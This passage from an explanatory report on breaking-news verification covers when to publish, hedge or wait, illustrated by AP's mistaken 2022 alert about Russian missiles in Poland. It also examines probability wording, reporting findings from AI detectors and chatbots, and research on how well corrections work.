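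Another remedy is to require one check that doesn't use AI. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about films against a data set, with both AI and manual tools available. Nine usually asked the AI first, then confirmed its answer by hand, and six did the reverse. On 55 occasions, people built their own chart after the automatic check finished. One participant switched to using mainly charts after the automatic check gave a wrong verdict. But another was "mostly sure" when two AI tools agreed, although those tools may make the same mistakes.

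None of the studies tested a required non-AI check on pictures during breaking news, and the evidence for the four remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | What the closest tests found | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the AI's | Separate judgements beat advice (Berger and colleagues), but people who had rated a headline beforehand still followed wrong verdicts (He and colleagues) | Whether writing down a judgement makes people resist a wrong verdict |
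| Show sources before the verdict | People caught about twice as many errors with source paragraphs as with an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | Hiding the AI's answer until people have read the sources |
| Let the tool answer "cannot tell" | Unsure answers still changed belief (DeVerna and colleagues) and trust (He and colleagues) | An answer that lists what the tool searched and what to check next |
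| Require one check without AI | People who had the full article caught about 74% of errors, but took 20 seconds longer per answer than those with an explanation (Irons and colleagues) | Making the check compulsory |

Recording a judgement before opening the detector takes the least effort, since a reporter can write one line on whether the picture seems genuine and why. The line also makes it easier to notice later if only the score changed the reporter's mind. For the check without AI, finding an earlier copy of the picture or footage from another camera is better than looking at the same file again, because a feature that misled the detector could also mislead the reporter.

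## Deciding when to publish, in what words, and how to correct

After checking a claim as far as the first hour allows, a newsroom can assert it, report who is making it and what remains unchecked, or wait. The right choice depends on how probable the claim is and how much harm a mistake would do, and an editor can roughly estimate both before anyone writes a headline.

### A threshold for asserting

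The rule for acting on a chatbot's verdict also works for publishing. If a correct early report is worth *B*, a wrong one costs *L* and the claim is right with probability *p*, asserting it pays on average only if

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If a wrong report does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, a newsroom should assert a claim only when it thinks the claim is more than 10/11, or about 91%, likely to be true. It should not assert a claim it thinks is 80% likely, because the average result is 0.8*B* − 0.2 × 10*B*, a loss of 1.2*B*, where *B* is the benefit of a correct report.

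The values in this table are invented. An attributed report is worth less than a flat assertion if the claim is true, but it does much less damage if the claim is false. Waiting halves the value of a true report but avoids publishing a false one.

| Choice | Result if the claim is true | Result if it is false | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert it now | +1 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Report who claims it and what is unchecked | +0.4 | −1 | +0.12 |
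| Wait for confirmation | +0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |

Waiting is best here because confirmation arrives while people still want the news. If confirmation took weeks and left a true report worth only 0.1, waiting would be worth 0.08 on average and the attributed report would be slightly better. Some facts take even longer to confirm, such as the cause of the al-Ahli hospital explosion, which is still disputed three years later.

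The table also shows why *B* is easy to overestimate. A newsroom that waits an hour can usually still publish, so asserting the claim now gains only the value the story would lose in that hour. If the story would lose a tenth of its value, and the hour would settle the question, asserting now is better than waiting only if the claim is more than 99% likely to be true (10/10.1).

No editor knows these values exactly, and people are often overconfident. But having to say whether a mistake would be five times or a hundred times as bad as being late at least makes an editor think about the consequences of a mistake.

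### When the report is a warning

Delay does the most harm when people could use the information to protect themselves. If failing to warn people of a real danger is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary warning, the probability threshold for publishing falls to 1/21, or about 5%. A newsroom would then be right to relay a warning that is probably mistaken, if it explains how uncertain the danger is.

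A warning rarely requires an attribution. People near an explosion need to know where it was and whether to stay indoors, not who caused it. An editor can publish the location and safety advice at once and name a culprit only when the attribution meets the 91% threshold.

The low threshold applies only if following a false warning is fairly harmless. Staying away from the windows unnecessarily does little harm, but an instruction to flee along a particular road could send people into danger if it is false, so a reporter should confirm it with whoever supposedly issued it. False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

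The word "likely" is a poor way to express such a risk. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, people who use avalanche forecasts interpreted "likely" as anything from under 10% to 100%. Ten of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, possibly because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high to a forecaster. A warning is clearer if it gives the number and what to do about the risk.

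### AP's alert about Poland

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two people at a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so it mattered greatly who had fired.

Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs what happened at the Associated Press from its internal messages. At 1:32 p.m. Eastern time, national security reporter James LaPorta wrote in a Slack channel that a senior US intelligence official had told him Russian missiles had crossed into Moldova and Poland. He described the source as "vetted by Ron Nixon", an AP vice president. When an editor asked whether to send an alert or get confirmation first, LaPorta replied that the decision was "above my pay grade". He could not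 write the story because he was at a doctor's appointment, and he said he had passed on all he knew.

Another editor wrote that she "would vote" for an alert and added, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this." The Ukrainian media organisation IMI's *Associated Press reporter fired over erroneous story on Russian attack* quotes these messages from *The Washington Post*. The deputy European news editor, believing that Nixon had approved the source, decided to publish. AP sent its alert at 1:41 p.m., nine minutes after the tip, citing "a senior U.S. intelligence official" as saying that Russian missiles had entered Poland, a NATO member, and killed two people.

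The editor's remark was about how often intelligence officials are wrong, but the relevant question was how much anyone could know so soon after the explosion. Semafor notes that the tip may have accurately described what senior officials believed at the time. Ukraine was also firing Russian-made missiles that day to shoot down the incoming ones, so even a correctly identified Russian-made missile was poor evidence of who launched it.

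AP had attributed the claim, so it had formally chosen the middle option. But readers could not judge an unnamed official, and other people soon dropped the attribution. *US intel confirms Russian missiles entered Polish territory* (2022), published by the Ukrainian site European Pravda, is timestamped 21:03. If that is Kyiv time, one official's statement had become a confirmation by US intelligence within 22 minutes. In the table above, an attributed report loses only 1 if the claim is false, which assumes that readers see and understand the attribution. When they don't, the loss is closer to 10.

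AP's rules could have stopped the alert at several points. AP's own report, *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022), describes the rules that applied, and its *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) gives them in more detail.

| AP's rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| A manager who knows the source's identity must approve the material | Nixon had approved the source for earlier stories but knew nothing about this one |
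| AP seeks more than one source, and holds the story while it looks | Editors briefly discussed a second source, then published |
| One source is enough in rare cases, if an authoritative figure gives information too detailed to doubt | The official was senior, but LaPorta had no further details |
| The story must explain why the source is anonymous | The first version gave no reason, and AP added one later |

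A second source would not necessarily have prevented the error. AP (2022), a later version of the story from the same day, cites a second person who confirmed that "apparent Russian missiles" had hit Poland. AP also added that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, blamed Russia. All three people may have been relying on the same early assumption, so AP needed to ask how each of them knew.

Later that day three US officials told AP that, according to preliminary assessments, Ukrainian forces had fired the missile at an incoming Russian one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) carried an updated AP story explaining that this contradicted the earlier official. Shortly after midnight AP sent newsrooms an advisory with the same message, and on Wednesday afternoon it took the original story offline and replaced it with a correction, according to *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian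 strike on Poland*, a *Washington Post* report carried by The Spokesman-Review. AP therefore took nine minutes to publish the error, about ten and a half hours to flag it to subscribers, and about a day to correct it.

AP suspended LaPorta on Thursday and dismissed him the following Monday. Its spokesperson said such decisions were not based on isolated incidents, but did not say what the other incidents were. AP believed LaPorta had broken the rule on vetting sources. In Semafor's more sympathetic account, LaPorta never wrote that Nixon had approved this particular story, and he left the decision to the editors. AP first told the *Post* that it did not expect to discipline the editors, but a day later Bauder reported, without details, that AP had taken other disciplinary action.

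The exchange took place in a chat channel, where a four-word note about vetting could be mistaken for approval. AP's standards editor told staff afterwards that the rules can become "muddled" when reporters put anonymous material straight into a chat. A one-minute form with boxes for the manager who approved use of the material, the second source and how each source knew the information would have shown that all three were missing.

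### What "likely" means

A newsroom can state how probable it thinks a claim is, as a middle option between asserting it and only attributing it. Intelligence agencies have standard vocabularies for this. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines seven terms: "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "unlikely" (20–45%), "roughly even chance" (45–55%), "likely" (55–80%), "very likely" (80–95%) and "almost certain" (95–99%). On this scale, a claim that has to pass the 91% threshold should normally be "almost certain", because most of the "very likely" range is below 91%.

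Other organisations use the same words for different numbers. The British figures here come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) and the last three rows from *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 55–80% | 80–95% |
| UK intelligence | about 55–75% | about 80–90% |
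| NATO | 60–90% | over 90% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% | 90–100% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% | 90–95% |

An American analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while a NATO analyst would call it only "likely". A reporter who quotes an agency's "likely" should therefore also give the probability range the agency assigns to that word.

Readers don't know these scales. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 volunteers, over half of them Australian, sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so an answer of 1–15% overlapped it by 10 of the 19 points the two ranges covered together, a score of 53%. The average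 score was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the sentence also gave the numbers in brackets. A link to the full table or a pop-up over the word helped much less.

*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a separate experiment with 1,202 people, which also found that people understood NATO's probability terms better with numbers beside them. Numbers alone worked well too. So "likely (55–80%)" is better than "likely", and the range avoids most of the false precision that many journalists feel a number implies.

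"Possible" is the least clear of the common probability words. Across 20 older studies, people put it at about 37% on average, but some meant almost zero and others about 50%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 AI models what probability the word conveys, and the average was about 51%. The models ranked the 11 terms in the study in the same order as people do, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. An editor who uses a model to shorten a story into an alert should compare the probability words in the two versions, because a model that reads "possible" as about 50% may replace it with a stronger word.

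Intelligence agencies also rate how likely a claim is separately from how good the evidence for it is, which they call confidence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, and American analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. After an explosion, an analyst might think it 70% likely that a rocket was responsible, but have low confidence in that estimate because nobody has visited the site. A headline with only "high confidence" omits the likelihood and makes the claim sound almost certain.

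### Headlines that lose their qualifications

Careful body text doesn't make up for a careless headline, because many people read nothing else. AP's standards staff note in *The challenge of brevity in the digital age* that short items are sometimes all an audience reads. *The New York Times* reached a similar conclusion in its editors' note on its coverage of the hospital explosion, singling out the headline and the alert.

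The Poland story lost its qualifications in several ways. Reuters' *Russian Missiles Hit Poland, Killing Two* (2022), as the Washington Free Beacon published it, attributes the claim to AP and adds that Reuters could not immediately confirm it, but the only qualification in the headline is the word "Report". On the CBS evening news, a reporter stressed that the missiles might be Russian or Ukrainian, but the network's tweet with the same report began "RUSSIAN MISSILE STRIKE". CNN accurately wrote that Poland had confirmed a "Russian-made missile" but did not mention that Ukraine also used Russian-made missiles, so most readers would have wrongly concluded that Russia had fired it.

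Attribution also has to be close to the claim. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?* tells reporters to put it in the same sentence, just before or just after the disputable fact. A headline is even safer if it stays true after someone else removes the attribution. "Explosion kills two in Polish village near Ukraine" would have been correct on Tuesday afternoon and still correct on Wednesday.

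An invented example shows how wording can follow the evidence. A fuel depot is burning in the port of Varn, and the regional governor blames neighbouring Ostland. A hurried editor might write "Ostland drones destroy Varn fuel depot, governor says", which contains three unchecked claims: that drones did it, that Ostland sent them and that the depot is destroyed.

| Evidence so far | Alert | Next two sentences |
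|---|---|---|
| One video that reporters have matched to the depot, and the governor's statement | Large fire at Varn fuel depot, cause unknown | The governor blamed Ostland but gave no evidence. We don't know whether anyone is hurt. |
| A second camera recorded a drone's engine just before the blast, and a weapons specialist says the damage fits | Drone probably caused Varn depot fire, unclear who sent it | We put the chance that it was a drone at 55–80%. Wreckage from the site could settle the question. |
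| Our reporter photographed drone wreckage in the crater, and Ostland's army admits the attack | Ostland drone hit Varn fuel depot | Ostland's army has acknowledged the strike. Our reporter saw the wreckage. |

The first version puts the governor's accusation in the body and notes there that he gave no evidence. The second gives only a probability and mentions what might change it, which ODNI also recommends to its analysts. For the third, the army's admission alone would be a weaker basis, since armies sometimes claim successes they have not had. None uses "destroy", because nobody has established how much of the depot is left.

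### Reporting what an AI tool found

News organisations' AI policies often deal first with text written by a model. AP requires staff to check automatically produced content thoroughly and to be open about it, and AP's *Examining AI's impact on journalism* names accuracy, fairness and speed as the values that should guide the use of AI. A detector's score or a chatbot's verdict raises a different problem, because journalists use it as evidence.

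AP's conditions for anonymous sources also work well for judging the output of AI tools. The material has to be information, not opinion or speculation, and the source has to be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A watermark decoder meets both conditions for a narrow question, because it measures whether a file contains a particular signal. A detector's score is closer to an opinion. A chatbot has no direct knowledge of an explosion, so only the pages it cites can count as sources.

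The same approach applies to wording. "Google's tool found its watermark, so Google's AI made or edited at least part of this picture" is a finding that readers can check. "AI detector proves photo is fake" presents a score as a fact and omits the error rate.

Photo policies can also keep altered evidence out of the news. AP's *Telling the Story* permits minor adjustments such as cropping and normal toning, but forbids digitally blurring a background. Under such a rule, a newsroom could not run an AI-sharpened frame like the one from the Minneapolis shooting as a photograph, even though the event was real.

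### What a correction can undo

A correction usually starts later and reaches fewer people than the false claim. After the Boston bombing, tweets accusing Sunil Tripathi outnumbered corrections by about five to one. *Asymmetric Decline Rather Than Backfire* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that corrections may also circulate mainly among people who already doubted the claim, or that opponents may quote them only to attack them.

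AP depended on hundreds of other newsrooms to pass on its correction. AP asks subscribers that used a false report to carry the correction too. One American station's page, AP's *Missile hit Polish village near Ukraine border, 2 killed* (2022), has the correction at the top. Its rewritten headline credits the new finding to the UN, although Jens Stoltenberg, who announced it, headed NATO. Another station's copy of the first story, AP's *US official*, still opened with the false sentence when someone saved it in 2025.

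People who read a correction may still believe part of the error, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read an invented news report in which a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish. The report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals and later retracts this, but many readers still hold the company responsible. One explanation is that people build a mental account of the event, and removing the cause leaves a gap they would rather not have.

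*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) tested this explanation on 435 people. It varied whether the accusation and the retraction came from credible journalists or less credible bloggers, and whether readers learned this before or after each statement. When readers knew beforehand, an accusation from a credible source had more lasting influence, and a retraction from a credible source removed more of that influence. When they found out afterwards, credibility made no difference. AP's alert opened with "a senior U.S. intelligence official", so its readers knew the source's rank before they read the claim, which probably made the error harder to correct.

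Careful experiments have not found that repeating a falsehood to correct it makes people believe it more, according to the evidence reviewed in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025). Journalists once worried that it would. People remember and believe the truth better when a correction shows the false statement, labelled as false, beside the true one. But the benefit fades. In one earlier study, belief in false statements had partly recovered a month later among people who had forgotten the correction, though it never rose above its original level.

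Reminders can slow that process. In one of two studies reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (*Journal of Communication*, 2026), simple prompts about accuracy made the effects of corrections last considerably longer. A newsroom could do something similar by restating an important correction in its next few stories about the event.

Correcting a post seems to do less to change how the person who wrote it posts later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) states its main result in its title. It also found that accounts whose earlier posts a language model had rated as more misleading published more original posts after their first correction. Better-rated corrections did not work measurably better. The main reason to correct a post is therefore to inform its audience.

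Editors also have a reason not to correct errors. In an experiment with 2,862 people, described in MediaPost's *When The Press Slips Up*, corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) adds that trust fell by a similar amount when somebody else pointed out the error, and that readers then learned less. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, concluded that "you're going to take the hit anyway". Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a mistake is evidence of how reliable the outlet is. The experiment measured reactions to a single error, so it can't show whether an outlet regains some of that trust by reliably correcting its errors for years.

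The evidence and AP's rules together suggest what a good correction contains:

- The word "correction". AP forbids euphemisms such as "clarifies" or "recasts" for a factual error.
- The name of whoever is making the correction, at the start.
- The false statement, marked as false, followed by the true one.
- Another explanation of the event, if there is one, with its degree of certainty. This fills the gap that the retraction leaves, although it often does not remove the error's influence completely.
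- Where the error came from and how long it was public.

Fox News' *Associated Press issues correction after reporting Russian missiles killed two people* (2022) quotes AP's correction, which does most of this. The correction repeats the false claim, attributes it to an anonymous senior American intelligence official, and explains that Ukraine had most likely fired the Russian-made missiles to defend itself against a Russian attack. It doesn't explain why AP relied on one person.

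Where a correction appears matters as much as what it says. AP accepts a note at the bottom of a story, but Trusting News, which trains journalists, says in *Be loud about mistakes and how you correct them* that corrections at the very bottom are hard to find. A newsroom that made its mistake in a phone alert should also send the correction as a phone alert, because many people who saw the first one never opened the story.

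### Publishing that a picture is genuine

Frequent debunks may make people doubt true news. *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record* (2026) cites research by Stoeckel and colleagues, who found that corrections from other social media users can make people rate both true and false news as less accurate. Added doubt about genuine footage of an atrocity is itself a harm.

Some newsrooms also publish findings that doubted material is authentic, as NPR did with the missile video from Minab and Alt News did with the photograph of the graves. X does not display Community Notes that confirm a post, so this reporting fills a gap. Search engines and chatbots can also find these articles. Grok and Gemini often corrected their mistakes about fakes once Full Fact had published its findings, and published confirmations could plausibly also help them with genuine pictures.

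Readers seem to accept such articles readily. In *Readers trust journalists less when they debunk rather than confirm claims* (The Conversation, 2024), researchers summarize their own studies, in which people were "quite trusting" of journalists who confirmed claims but more suspicious of debunks, except where they already disbelieved the claim. The studies were about claims in general, so nobody has yet shown that a confirmation changes the minds of people who have called a war photograph fake.

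A mistaken confirmation is also more dangerous when it is easy to believe. If Hey and colleagues are right, a false statement from a trusted newsroom is especially hard to retract, so calling a picture genuine should require at least as much evidence as any other claim. A pass from a detector falls far short of that, but the original file, footage from a second camera or a satellite image of the same place might be enough.

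A confirmation should show the exact picture, explain how anyone can repeat the check, and state what remains unconfirmed. For the photograph from Minab it could read: "This picture of newly dug graves is genuine. It matches satellite images of the cemetery from 1 and 4 March. We have not confirmed how many of the graves are for victims of the school strike." The last sentence keeps readers from mistaking a finding about the photograph for one about the death toll. If the toll later changes, the newsroom won't have to withdraw what it wrote about the picture.
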